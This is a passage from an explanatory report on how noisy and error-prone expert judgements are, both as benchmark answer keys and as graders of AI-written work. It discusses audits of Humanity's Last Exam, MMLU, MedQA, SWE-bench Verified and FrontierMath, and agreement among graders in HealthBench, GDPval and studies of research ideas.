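Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed. They judged 65% of the misses to be plain mistakes. For example, a reviewer looking for evidence of document destruction had marked an email as irrelevant even though its sender mentions shredding until 11am. They attributed another 31% to misunderstandings of the senior lawyer's guidelines and considered only 4% open to debate. The 4% figure is probably too low, because they examined only documents that both a software-assisted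 team and the senior lawyer had called relevant. Even so, many of these errors seem to come from inattention, which clearer definitions would do little to prevent. Pathologists, by contrast, disagree about atypia largely because the category has no clear boundary.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, and divide it into three kinds. Suppose three radiologists each score the same four scans twice, some weeks apart, from 0 (certainly harmless) to 10 (certainly cancer). These invented scores contain all three kinds of noise.

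| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 | Scan 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 1, then 1 | 4, then 4 | 5, then 3 | 7, then 7 | 4 |
| Radiologist B | 2, then 2 | 2, then 4 | 7, then 7 | 8, then 8 | 5 |
| Radiologist C | 3, then 3 | 5, then 5 | 8, then 6 | 9, then 9 | 6 |
| Average | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Level noise is a consistent difference between raters. Radiologist A averages 4 and radiologist C averages 6, so A is generally less suspicious.

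Pattern noise is a rater's own reaction to particular cases. A usually scores one point below the group, so A should average 3 on scan 2 and 5 on scan 3. A instead averages 4 on both, because something about scan 2 worries A more than it worries the others and something about scan 3 worries A less.

Occasion noise is the difference between one rater's judgements of the same case at different times, such as when rater A gives scan 3 a score of 5 and later a score of 3.

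The three kinds of noise add up when measured as variances. Level noise is 0.67, pattern noise 0.33 and occasion noise 0.25. Their sum, 1.25, is the average variance of the six scores that each scan received. Subtracting each radiologist's usual deviation from the group would remove the level noise but leave the rest. If each radiologist had read every scan only once, nobody could have told pattern noise from occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate the two for the physicians who graded chatbot answers, because no physician graded the same answer twice.

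Noise matters most near a decision threshold. If patients with a score of 5 or more have a biopsy, all three radiologists would always send the fourth patient for one and would never send the first. Only radiologist C would send the second patient. Radiologist A would send the third patient after the first reading but not after the second.

In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ among an international group*, nine breast pathologists graded the same set of more than 400 slides, and some tended to give lower grades than others, which is level noise. The gap between 490 and 1,430 relevant documents also looks like level noise, although the original attorneys may have had different instructions.

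Measuring occasion noise requires repeated readings. *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis* reports three rounds of breast ultrasound readings in which readers described features of each mass, such as its shape and margin. Readers' agreement with their own earlier descriptions had a kappa of 0.77 after one month, 0.66 after two and 0.56 after three, so some of the agreement after one month may have come from remembering the images. For the boundary of the mass, kappa was never higher than 0.53. Pathologists who reread breast slides after nine months or more contradict their own diagnoses of atypia almost as often as they contradict each other's.

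### What "expert level" can mean

Suppose a developer reports that an AI system reads breast biopsies at expert level because it matches a reference diagnosis 90% of the time. On Elmore and colleagues' slides, 90% would be far better than practising pathologists and about equal to the panel members' first diagnoses. On the ordinary mix of biopsies from women in their fifties, it would be slightly worse than practising pathologists, who would match the reference about 92% of the time. It would be clearly worse than their 96% if every slide showed invasive cancer, but better than the specialists on the panel if every slide showed atypia.

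How a system compares with human experts also depends on who supplied the reference labels. In *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation*, three experts agreed on diagnoses for 240 digital slides, and 87 practising pathologists read subsets of the same slides. A system trained on one panel's labels can learn where that panel draws the line between atypia and DCIS, which outside pathologists have had no chance to do. It could then outscore them without being better at predicting which patients will develop cancer. For the Verizon documents, a system needed an F1 of only 0.28 to match a professional team when the original attorneys' decisions were the reference, but 0.68 when the senior lawyer's were.

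Experts in these tests also work under restrictions they don't have in practice. The pathologists in Elmore and colleagues' study wanted a second opinion on 36% of their readings but could not get one. They matched the panel in 63% of those readings, compared with 82% of the others. A system that equals their overall score has matched pathologists working alone from a single slide, which is a lower standard than a hospital diagnosis that a colleague has reviewed.

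## How often are expert-written test questions and answers wrong?

Auditors of well-known AI tests have found faults in anywhere from about 6% to more than 40% of the questions, and some of the hardest tests had the highest rates. Two pathologists can disagree about atypia without either being wrong, because the category has no sharp boundary, but an exam question is supposed to have one right answer, which the expert who writes it knows. Developers treat that answer as ground truth for every model they test.

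### The making of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, and about 41% of the questions are in mathematics. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The Center for AI Safety and the data-labelling company Scale AI released the test in early 2025 and later described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions and gave each one a short reference answer and a rationale explaining why the answer is right. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could be a co-author of the paper.

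Several leading models had to fail a question before it went to a human reviewer. On multiple-choice questions, they had to do worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Reviewers with a graduate degree in the field then gave each question one to three reviews, mainly to help its author improve it. About 6,000 questions remained after this round. In a second round, organisers and reviewers approved the best of these for the final test, part of which is kept private to detect models that have memorised the public questions.

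*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did not require reviewers to make sure that the answers were right. They could skip a full check of the rationale if it would take more than five minutes. In that time, a reviewer could see that the hummingbird question is clear and difficult, but probably couldn't find out how many tendons there are unless they study bird anatomy.

### FutureHouse's audit and the makers' reply

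FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried its agents on HLE's biology and chemistry questions and found some of the reference answers puzzling. In 2025 it published an audit of the questions without images. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as a mix of human review and AI-backed analysis. Specialists compared the answers and rationales for 150 questions with published research, which directly contradicted 29 ± 3.7% of them and supported about half. The remaining fifth depended on assumptions or opinion.

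FutureHouse calls the 3.7 points a 95% confidence interval, but with 150 questions that is the size of one standard error, √(0.29 × 0.71 / 150). A 95% interval would run from about 22% to 36%.

One disputed question asks how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine stays usable after it is opened in a sterile environment. The reference answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US pharmacy standard as allowing an hour for vials but not for ampoules, whose contents should be used immediately. FutureHouse has a weaker case against another reference answer, which says that adult snakeflies eat nectar. It found no good source for the claim, but conceded that an obscure record of a snakefly eating nectar may exist. The answer is therefore a poor one for a test, though not necessarily false.

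Phan and colleagues then ran their own review and added it to their paper. They found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the reference answers in biology, chemistry and health, and with 15.4% across the whole public set.

Much of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how many experts had to object before a question was flagged. If one objection is enough, the makers' figure for biology, chemistry and health rises from 18% to 25%, which is within the uncertainty range of FutureHouse's 29%. The two audits also covered slightly different questions, and FutureHouse counted conflicts with the literature, while the makers counted disagreement among experts.

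Neither rule for counting objections is clearly right. If each of three reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of sound questions, independently of the others, about 14% of the sound questions will draw at least one objection. Counting a question as wrong after a single objection can therefore make a good test look bad. But on a question about ampoules, the lone dissenter may be the only one of the three who knows the pharmacy standard, and requiring several objections would discard that reviewer's objection. For HLE's biology and chemistry questions, the evidence allows only a rough estimate that between a sixth and a third are wrong or unsupported.

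### HLE-Verified and HLE-Diamond

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was a larger audit that covered all 2,500 questions. It passed 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Outside experts first judged the question, the answer and the rationale separately. Several leading models attempted each question eight times to see whether they could reproduce the reference answer, and in-house experts then decided whether to pass the question. For questions that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose between or combined them.

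The figure of 1,143 covers more than wrong answers. Zhai and colleagues sorted defects into 19 types, only one of which is a plainly incorrect final answer. Five types concern the question, such as a missing condition or garbled notation. Ten concern the rationale, and these include steps that are merely unnecessary. An expert might repair a question by adding an assumption that every specialist would have made, or by completing a formula whose meaning was already clear, and the original answer could still be correct.

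An "uncertain" question is not necessarily wrong either. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could settle what was correct. They were more cautious in other subjects and classed questions that rested on subjective conventions as uncertain. Engineering, the humanities, the social sciences and miscellaneous subjects make up about 22% of HLE, or some 550 questions, so many of the 689 uncertain questions may have been classed that way because of their subject alone.

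The models' scores give a rough idea of how many defects were serious. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on HLE-Verified than on HLE. On items whose original question or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If both comparisons cover the same set of questions and the whole gain came from the wrong items, those items would make up about a quarter of the test (using the midpoints, 8.5 / 35 = 24%). That share is well below the 46% that Zhai and colleagues revised, and fairly close to the other audits' estimates.

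Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, some of them in its Qwen team, which builds language models that compete on HLE. Alibaba therefore benefits if the test turns out to have understated what models can do. The experts had the final say over every repair, which is some protection. But models also helped identify suspect answers and sometimes proposed corrections, so a higher score on the corrected test doesn't by itself prove that the corrections were right.

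The original makers have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE with it in October 2026, without giving an error rate for the new set. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but only 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge questions. Perhaps the models don't know enough obscure facts. Wrong reference answers would produce the same pattern if they were more common among the knowledge questions. The scores alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

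### How a difficulty filter concentrates errors

FutureHouse blamed HLE's errors on the rule that a question could be included only if models failed it. It thought the rule encouraged trick questions, such as one asking for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The reference answer is oganesson, but scientists have made only five atoms of it and predict that it would be a solid rather than a gas.

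The rule would concentrate errors even if every contributor wrote in good faith. It keeps hard questions that the model got wrong, but also questions that the model got right and that were marked wrong because the reference answer is incorrect.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 5% have wrong reference answers. Models "miss" 98% of those 50 questions, since they will rarely hit on the same wrong answer, but only 20% of the 950 sound ones. The filter keeps 49 wrong questions and 190 sound ones, so 49 of 239, or about 21%, are wrong. In general, if a share e of submissions is wrong, and models miss a share w of the wrong questions and a share s of the sound ones, the share of wrong questions after filtering is

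ew / (ew + (1 − e)s)

The result gets worse as models improve, because they fail fewer of the sound questions and go on failing nearly all the wrong ones.

| Sound questions that models miss | Sound questions kept | Wrong questions kept | Share of kept questions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 760 | 49 | 6% |
| 20% | 190 | 49 | 21% |
| 5% | 48 | 49 | 51% |

Human reviewers can undo this, but they have to be very accurate. In the middle row, they would need to catch about 80% of the wrong questions and reject none of the sound ones to bring the error rate back to the original 5%. Reviewers who aren't required to spend more than five minutes on a rationale are unlikely to manage that. The real numbers for HLE are unknown, because nobody knows how many submissions were wrong to begin with.

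Removing easy questions from an existing test has the same effect. For its version of CritPt, a test of research-level physics, Artificial Analysis started with 70 questions and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. This was sensible, because a question that every model answers correctly doesn't help a developer compare models. But if four of the 70 had wrong answers, all four would almost certainly be among the 40 that remained, raising the error rate from 6% to 10%. The true number of wrong answers may well be lower, because the questions had been revised.

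### The highest score a perfect model can get

Wrong reference answers also limit how high a score can go. If 18% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will disagree with the reference on those 18% and score about 82%. More generally,

measured score = (1 − e)a + em

where e is now the share of wrong reference answers in the finished test, a is the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and m is how often it gives the same wrong answer as the reference.

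This hardly mattered when HLE was new. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. Even if 18% of the reference answers were wrong and o1 never matched one of them, its accuracy on the other questions was only about 10%. For a model that scores 70%, the same correction gives an accuracy of 85%. A developer who didn't know about the errors would think the model could gain another 30 points, when it could gain only 12. The errors also shrink the differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points shows up as 8.2.

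The 82% ceiling depends on the 18% figure, which measures experts' disagreement in three subjects. The 15.4% for the whole public set implies a ceiling of about 85%, and FutureHouse's 29% implies 71% for biology and chemistry. A model can also score above the ceiling by giving the same wrong answers as the reference. It may have seen those answers in training, or it may rely on the same misleading source as the person who wrote the question. FutureHouse found a possible source of this kind for the ampoule answer, a presentation slide that also leads AI research tools to say one hour.

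### Errors in other tests

Tests that weren't filtered by difficulty also contain errors. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test that students assembled largely from existing exams and practice questions. For MMLU-Redux, Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 of its questions, 100 from each of 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contained errors. The rate was much higher in some subjects, including virology, where 57% of the checked questions had errors.

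MedQA consists of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In 2024, researchers at Google had at least three physicians re-examine each test question and judged 7.4% unfit for evaluating a model. About half of those lacked necessary information, such as an image the question referred to. The reference answer was wrong for 2.9% of all test questions.

In coding tests, the reference answer is often a program that checks whether the model's code works. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real repairs to open-source software, which OpenAI paid experienced developers to screen in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of these had faulty checks that rejected working code. Some checks required a specific function name that wasn't in the task description, and others tested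 for features the description hadn't asked for.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole test, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 didn't solve reliably. Based on the difficulty calculation, errors should be more common among those tasks. The roughly 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the 500, and the true share is at least that high, because OpenAI didn't audit the rest.

FrontierMath is a test made up of original mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, so checking an answer by solving the problem takes a vetter just as long. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to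 part of it.

The table sets these audits side by side. They count different things, so the percentages don't rank the tests by quality.

| Test | What the auditors examined | Result | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, audited by FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry questions without images | 29% | Answers that published research contradicts |
| HLE, audited by its makers | Biology, chemistry and health questions | 18% | Answers that experts dispute |
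| HLE-Verified | All 2,500 public questions | 46% revised, 28% uncertain | Defects in the question, answer or rationale; unresolved doubts |
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | 42% | Problems that Epoch AI corrected or removed |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 59%, or at least 16% of all 500 tasks | Checks that reject working code |
| MedQA | The test questions | 7.4% | Wrong answers, missing information and ambiguity |
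| MMLU | 5,700 questions in 57 subjects | 6.5% (estimate for the whole test) | Errors of any kind |

### Models as error finders

Solving 350 research-level problems again by hand would take mathematicians years of combined work, so Epoch AI used models to look for likely errors. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that this AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, but promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. A month later, it corrected or removed 42% of the problems, which suggests that the models had not raised many false alarms, although some of the corrections may have been for less serious errors.

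Models are useful for finding wrong reference answers in subjects where they are unlikely to agree on a wrong answer. If several models work through a problem separately and all get 1,729 when the reference answer is 1,728, either the models all made the same mistake or the mathematician who wrote the reference answer made one. An expert can then check the step where the solutions differ, which takes much less time than solving the problem from scratch. In some cases, a formal proof checker can determine which answer is correct.

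Skipping expert review of the flagged questions is dangerous. For example, a test might have 1,000 questions, 180 of them with wrong reference answers. A model that gets 70% of the 820 sound questions right and never matches a wrong reference answer scores 57%. A group of similar models then flags 162 of the questions with wrong reference answers, but also 123 sound questions on which the models share a misconception. The first model gets 246 sound questions wrong, including all 123 of those flagged.

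If experts review the flags and remove only the 162 wrong questions, the model's score rises to 68%, close to its true 70%. If the test's owner removes everything that the models flagged, the score rises to 80%. The cleaned test has very few wrong answers left, but it overstates the model's ability by 10 points because it has lost half of the sound questions that the model couldn't answer, which are the ones a developer most needs to keep.

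Experts may also be swayed by a fluent explanation of why the reference answer is wrong. Showing them both answers without revealing which came from the model can help prevent this. It also helps to check a random sample of unflagged questions, because a model that has learned the same error as the reference answer, such as the one-hour rule for ampoules, will agree with it, and the question won't be flagged.

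## How reliable are experts at grading AI-written work?

There is no single correct version of a chatbot's advice to a patient or an AI-written sales presentation that an expert could write down in advance, so someone has to grade each piece of work on its merits. Physicians have graded such work against lists of criteria, professionals from 44 occupations have compared two pieces at a time, and AI researchers have given scores out of ten. Agreement among graders ranges from nearly perfect to barely better than chance, depending largely on what they had to judge.

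### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI built HealthBench because many earlier medical tests lacked "rigorous validation against expert medical opinion", according to a company post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. It worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Together they created 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, covering 26 medical specialties, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

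Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. An answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. An automated grader, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the answer meets. The score is the answer's total points divided by the maximum possible.

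Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, illustrates the scoring with a woman who has diabetes and is afraid of needles. An answer can earn 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points if it invents clinical information. An answer that does everything except address her fear, but also invents clinical information, would get 5 + 7 + 4 − 8 = 8 of 22 points, or 36%.

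These weights are also expert judgements. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival medical test, objects that HealthBench's physicians gave no clear reason for ranking one criterion above another. Two physicians could agree on everything the answer contains and still score it differently if one gave more weight to the fear of needles.

HealthBench also has 34 "consensus" criteria, which describe behaviours that matter in many conversations, such as referring an emergency patient appropriately. OpenAI had physicians apply these criteria to chatbot answers and compared their verdicts with one another and with GPT-4.1's. Borgohain and Mariathas report that OpenAI put agreement at 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the model.

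That range is close to the physicians' macro F1 against one another, which ran from 0.57 to 0.73 across the themes. It can't be the share of matching verdicts, because pairs of physicians gave the same verdict about 78% of the time, and 70% even in the theme with the most disagreement. Physicians marked a criterion as met in 77% of their verdicts, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, and 78% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.4.

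GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 is best judged against how well physicians agree with one another. On a random sample of 3,000 physician decisions, Agnoli and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians compared with one another. The model therefore matched a physician's verdict about as well as a second physician did. But OpenAI collected these verdicts only for the 34 consensus criteria. Most of HealthBench's roughly 48,000 criteria apply to only one conversation each, and physicians might agree more or less about those.

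Grades can depend heavily on whether the criteria are general or specific. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. GPT-4.1 found no factual errors in 93.4% of the overviews that it checked against the general criterion. Some rubrics also named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to look for, and 28% of the overviews that had passed the general check contained one. The grader apparently missed errors until a physician told it what to look for. A human grader without the relevant specialist knowledge could easily do the same.

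### When physicians edited the models' answers

OpenAI also had physicians write answers to HealthBench conversations. Physicians working without AI scored 0.13. Those who could start from answers by OpenAI's September 2024 models scored 0.31, higher than those models scored alone. With answers from the April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3, physicians scored 0.48, and the models alone scored 0.49.

The doctors' score of 0.13 doesn't measure clinical competence, because the criteria list everything an ideal answer would contain, and writing such an answer is a different job from answering a patient. Other physicians wrote the criteria, and they presumably knew what their colleagues could do. According to The Decoder, OpenAI itself cautions that doctors don't normally write chat-style responses. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, so a doctor who gives a short, correct answer loses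 many points. Similarly, 89% of the accuracy points that Google's overviews lost were for missing content rather than false statements.

The result for the newer models is more informative because the physicians started with a long answer and only needed to improve it, but they didn't do so by HealthBench's measure. They may still have made changes that the rubrics don't reward, such as cutting advice that would confuse the patient. GPT-4.1 was also grading its own answers against edited versions of them, so a difference of 0.01 is hard to interpret.

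### Why physicians disagree about the same answer

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out where disagreement between physicians comes from. Their data cover 186 physicians and 29,511 cases, each of which is one criterion applied to one chatbot answer. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

They first modelled each verdict, counted as 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", as a sum:

verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + leftover

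The model then estimates how much each part varies.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Leftover | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Measured by standard deviation, a typical physician marks criteria as met about 7 percentage points more or less often than average, while a typical criterion is marked as met 17 points more or less often than average. Some physicians are stricter or more lenient than others, but this explains little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

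They interpret the leftover variation as pattern noise plus occasion noise, which overstates the noise. The model has no term for the individual answer, so when every physician agrees that one answer is excellent and another is terrible, that difference still goes into the leftover variation.

The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the leftover variance is disagreement between physicians. For two verdicts of 0 or 1 on the same case, the variance within the case is half the probability that they differ, here 0.22 / 2 = 0.11. Subtracting the part due to differences in the physicians' general leniency leaves about 0.106 for disagreement over particular cases. That is 58% of the total variance, by far the largest component even after this split. The remaining 0.042 of the leftover variance, about 23% of the total, comes from differences between answers that the physicians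 agreed about.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that almost none of the factors they could measure predict which cases physicians will disagree on. The criterion explains 15.8% of the variation in verdicts, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. No two medical specialties differed significantly. A model using the length and wording of the text ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Physicians grading in their own specialty agreed no better, although the data didn't include specialties, so the researchers inferred them from the cases each physician had received.

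An answer's quality made some difference to how often physicians disagreed about it. They disagreed on 1.9% of cases where nearly all the verdicts were favourable, compared with 38.5% where fewer than half were, and they disagreed most on borderline answers. This is partly arithmetic, because two physicians whose verdicts average 50% must have disagreed. When Borgohain and Mariathas estimated an answer's quality without the verdict in question, quality explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

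Missing information was the other clear influence on disagreement. For 8,526 cases, a separate group of physicians judged whether the conversation involved any uncertainty, and of what kind. Uncertainty was reducible if, for instance, the patient had left out an important detail, and irreducible if medicine has no settled answer. The physician graders disagreed on 28.0% of the cases with reducible uncertainty, 13.4% of those with only irreducible uncertainty and 13.2% of those with none.

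The odds of disagreement are the share of disputed cases divided by the share of undisputed ones. They were 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.39 with reducible uncertainty and 0.132 / 0.868 = 0.15 without any, which gives the odds ratio of 2.55. The odds ratio for irreducible uncertainty was 1.01. Physicians can apparently agree that an answer handles an open medical question well, even if they would answer the question differently.

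Borgohain and Mariathas did not test whether adding the missing details would make physicians agree more. They compared different conversations and did not rewrite any of the vague ones. Vague conversations may also have criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the chatbot asked for enough context. The three categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even with the details added.

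The rest can't be broken down further with these data, because they include no repeat gradings and 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so a split has no majority. Two physicians picked at random would disagree about 22% of the time if every case had a clear majority verdict from which one physician in eight dissented. The rate would be the same if all physicians agreed on 56% of cases and split evenly on the other 44%. More graders would settle the disputed cases in the first situation, but not in the second.

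### Comparing whole pieces of work in GDPval

A rubric can rarely cover a professional's work completely. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts judge finished work from 44 occupations, including nursing, law, journalism and engineering. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished product, such as a legal memo, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The full test has 1,320 tasks, and experts reviewed each at least three times before OpenAI accepted it.

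For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the human product with a model's. They saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, which they ranked. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI collected three products from each model for each task and had three experts grade each one, so testing a single model took 1,980 comparisons. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

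Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement by scoring a preference for the model as 1, a preference for the human as 0 and a tie as 0.5. For two experts with scores H₁ and H₂, agreement is the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two experts score 0% if they prefer different products and 50% if only one of them calls a tie. The average score was 71%. Tossing a coin would have produced 50%, and choosing at random among all three verdicts would have produced 56%, so the experts were clearly not guessing, but they were well short of perfect agreement.

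OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which reached 66% agreement with the experts. Agreement was lower on work by OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because language models tend to favour their own writing. The grader also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some of which required internet access or software it didn't have. Patwardhan and colleagues consider the grader a useful proxy for experts but not a full substitute.

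The experts agreed most on the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. As models improve, more comparisons are close, and the verdict depends more on who is grading. Borderline answers in HealthBench caused disagreement for the same reason.

A second round of grading contradicted some of the verdicts. Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 products that had lost to the human's and had other experts rate how bad the failures were. In 23% of ratings, the second expert thought GPT-5's product was the better one. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with catastrophic failures making up about 3%.

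This doesn't mean GPT-5 deserved to win 23% more often, because OpenAI re-examined only its defeats. If first verdicts are unreliable, a second look at its victories would overturn some of those too. To reverse a verdict, the second experts had to choose an option stating that they disagreed with the original grader. People may be reluctant to do that, in which case blind regrading would have produced more reversals.

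### What it costs to check the work

Experts new to a task took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's output, which cost $86 at median US wages for the occupation. Doing the task from scratch took 404 minutes and cost $361. Patwardhan and colleagues think the wage figures are probably too low for people as experienced as their graders.

These figures determine whether a model saves its user any time. Suppose a professional has GPT-5 try a task once, reviews the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. If M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time to do the task by hand and w the chance that the model's work is better than a human's, the expected time is

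M + R + (1 − w)H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of its comparisons. If a professional spends 109 minutes checking each result and 404 minutes redoing the 61% that fall short, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as a person, but the professional finishes only 1.12 times as fast once checking and redoing are included. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the professional would have finished sooner working alone.

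The formula assumes that the reviewer accepts the model's product exactly when it is the better one, which is optimistic given agreement of 71%. A reviewer who rejects good work wastes nearly seven hours redoing it. One who accepts bad work may do more harm than the formula reflects, because it doesn't account for catastrophic mistakes. On the other hand, professionals who reject a first attempt can tell the model what to fix, and they get faster at checking its work with practice.

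### How style reveals the author

Blinding means not telling graders who produced the work, and it is supposed to stop them from favouring people or machines. Removing names isn't always enough. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style unchanged, and they acknowledge that experts may have guessed who wrote what.

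In Kim and colleagues' study of peer reviews, scientists could probably tell AI reviews from human ones by their format. The AI reviewers presented each criticism as a claim followed by quotations and comments, while the human reviewers wrote in ordinary prose. The format may also have raised the AI reviewers' scores directly, since one of the three things the scientists rated was whether a criticism came with enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms succeeded on all three 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. Some of that advantage could come from the instruction to quote evidence, which the human reviewers were not given.

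Another way to hide the author is to rewrite everything in one style. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model rewrite human and AI research proposals in the same style and format, and one of the researchers checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to identify the AI proposals were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Length remained a possible clue, because the AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902.

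Rewriting a proposal to hide who wrote it works because reviewers aren't meant to judge its style. In GDPval, rewriting would also hide the author better, but the experts would no longer be grading the work that a client receives. Graders there preferred Claude Opus 4.1 partly for its document formatting and slide layout, which also matter to a client who has paid for a presentation. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when OpenAI told it to check its layouts and calculations before submitting and improved the software around it.

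### Scoring research ideas before anyone has tried them

The research proposals were still very hard to score, even though their authorship was well hidden. Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language, to write one idea each. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the AI ideas. The 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, spending about half an hour on each. They scored the ideas from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility and expected effectiveness, and also gave an overall score.

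In Si and colleagues' study, reviewers rated the AI ideas more novel than the human ones, with average scores of 5.64 and 4.84. To measure agreement, the researchers split each idea's reviewers into two groups, used one group's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarter of the ideas, and checked how well the other group's scores matched. They matched 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% for reviewers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, and 71.9% for papers about language models at ICLR 2024, another leading AI conference. Conference reviewers can look at finished experiments, which probably helps them agree.

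Later papers reanalysed 98 of these ideas. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) found that two reviewers of the same idea gave it the same novelty score 19.6% of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. Their scores differed by 1.80 points on average. Given the overall spread of scores, two picked at random from different ideas would differ by about 2 points, so scores for the same idea were only slightly closer. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) estimates the reliability of an idea's average score at 0.415 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a 95% interval from 0.113 to 0.605.

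A difference of 0.8 points between the average scores for AI and human ideas can still be real, because each average comes from more than a hundred reviews. But a developer can't rely on two or three reviewers to pick the ten best ideas from a list.

A smaller study, *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), had better results. Two experts compared pairs of proposals and agreed on 12 of 15 pairs for likely impact and 13 of 15 for originality. Choosing between two proposals may be easier than scoring one, and some of the proposals came from a small, basic model that experts may have found easy to reject. With only 15 pairs, the true rate of agreement on impact could be from about 52% to 96%.

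*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested the ideas by randomly assigning each of 43 researchers a human idea or an AI idea to carry out. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas had come from.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
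|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
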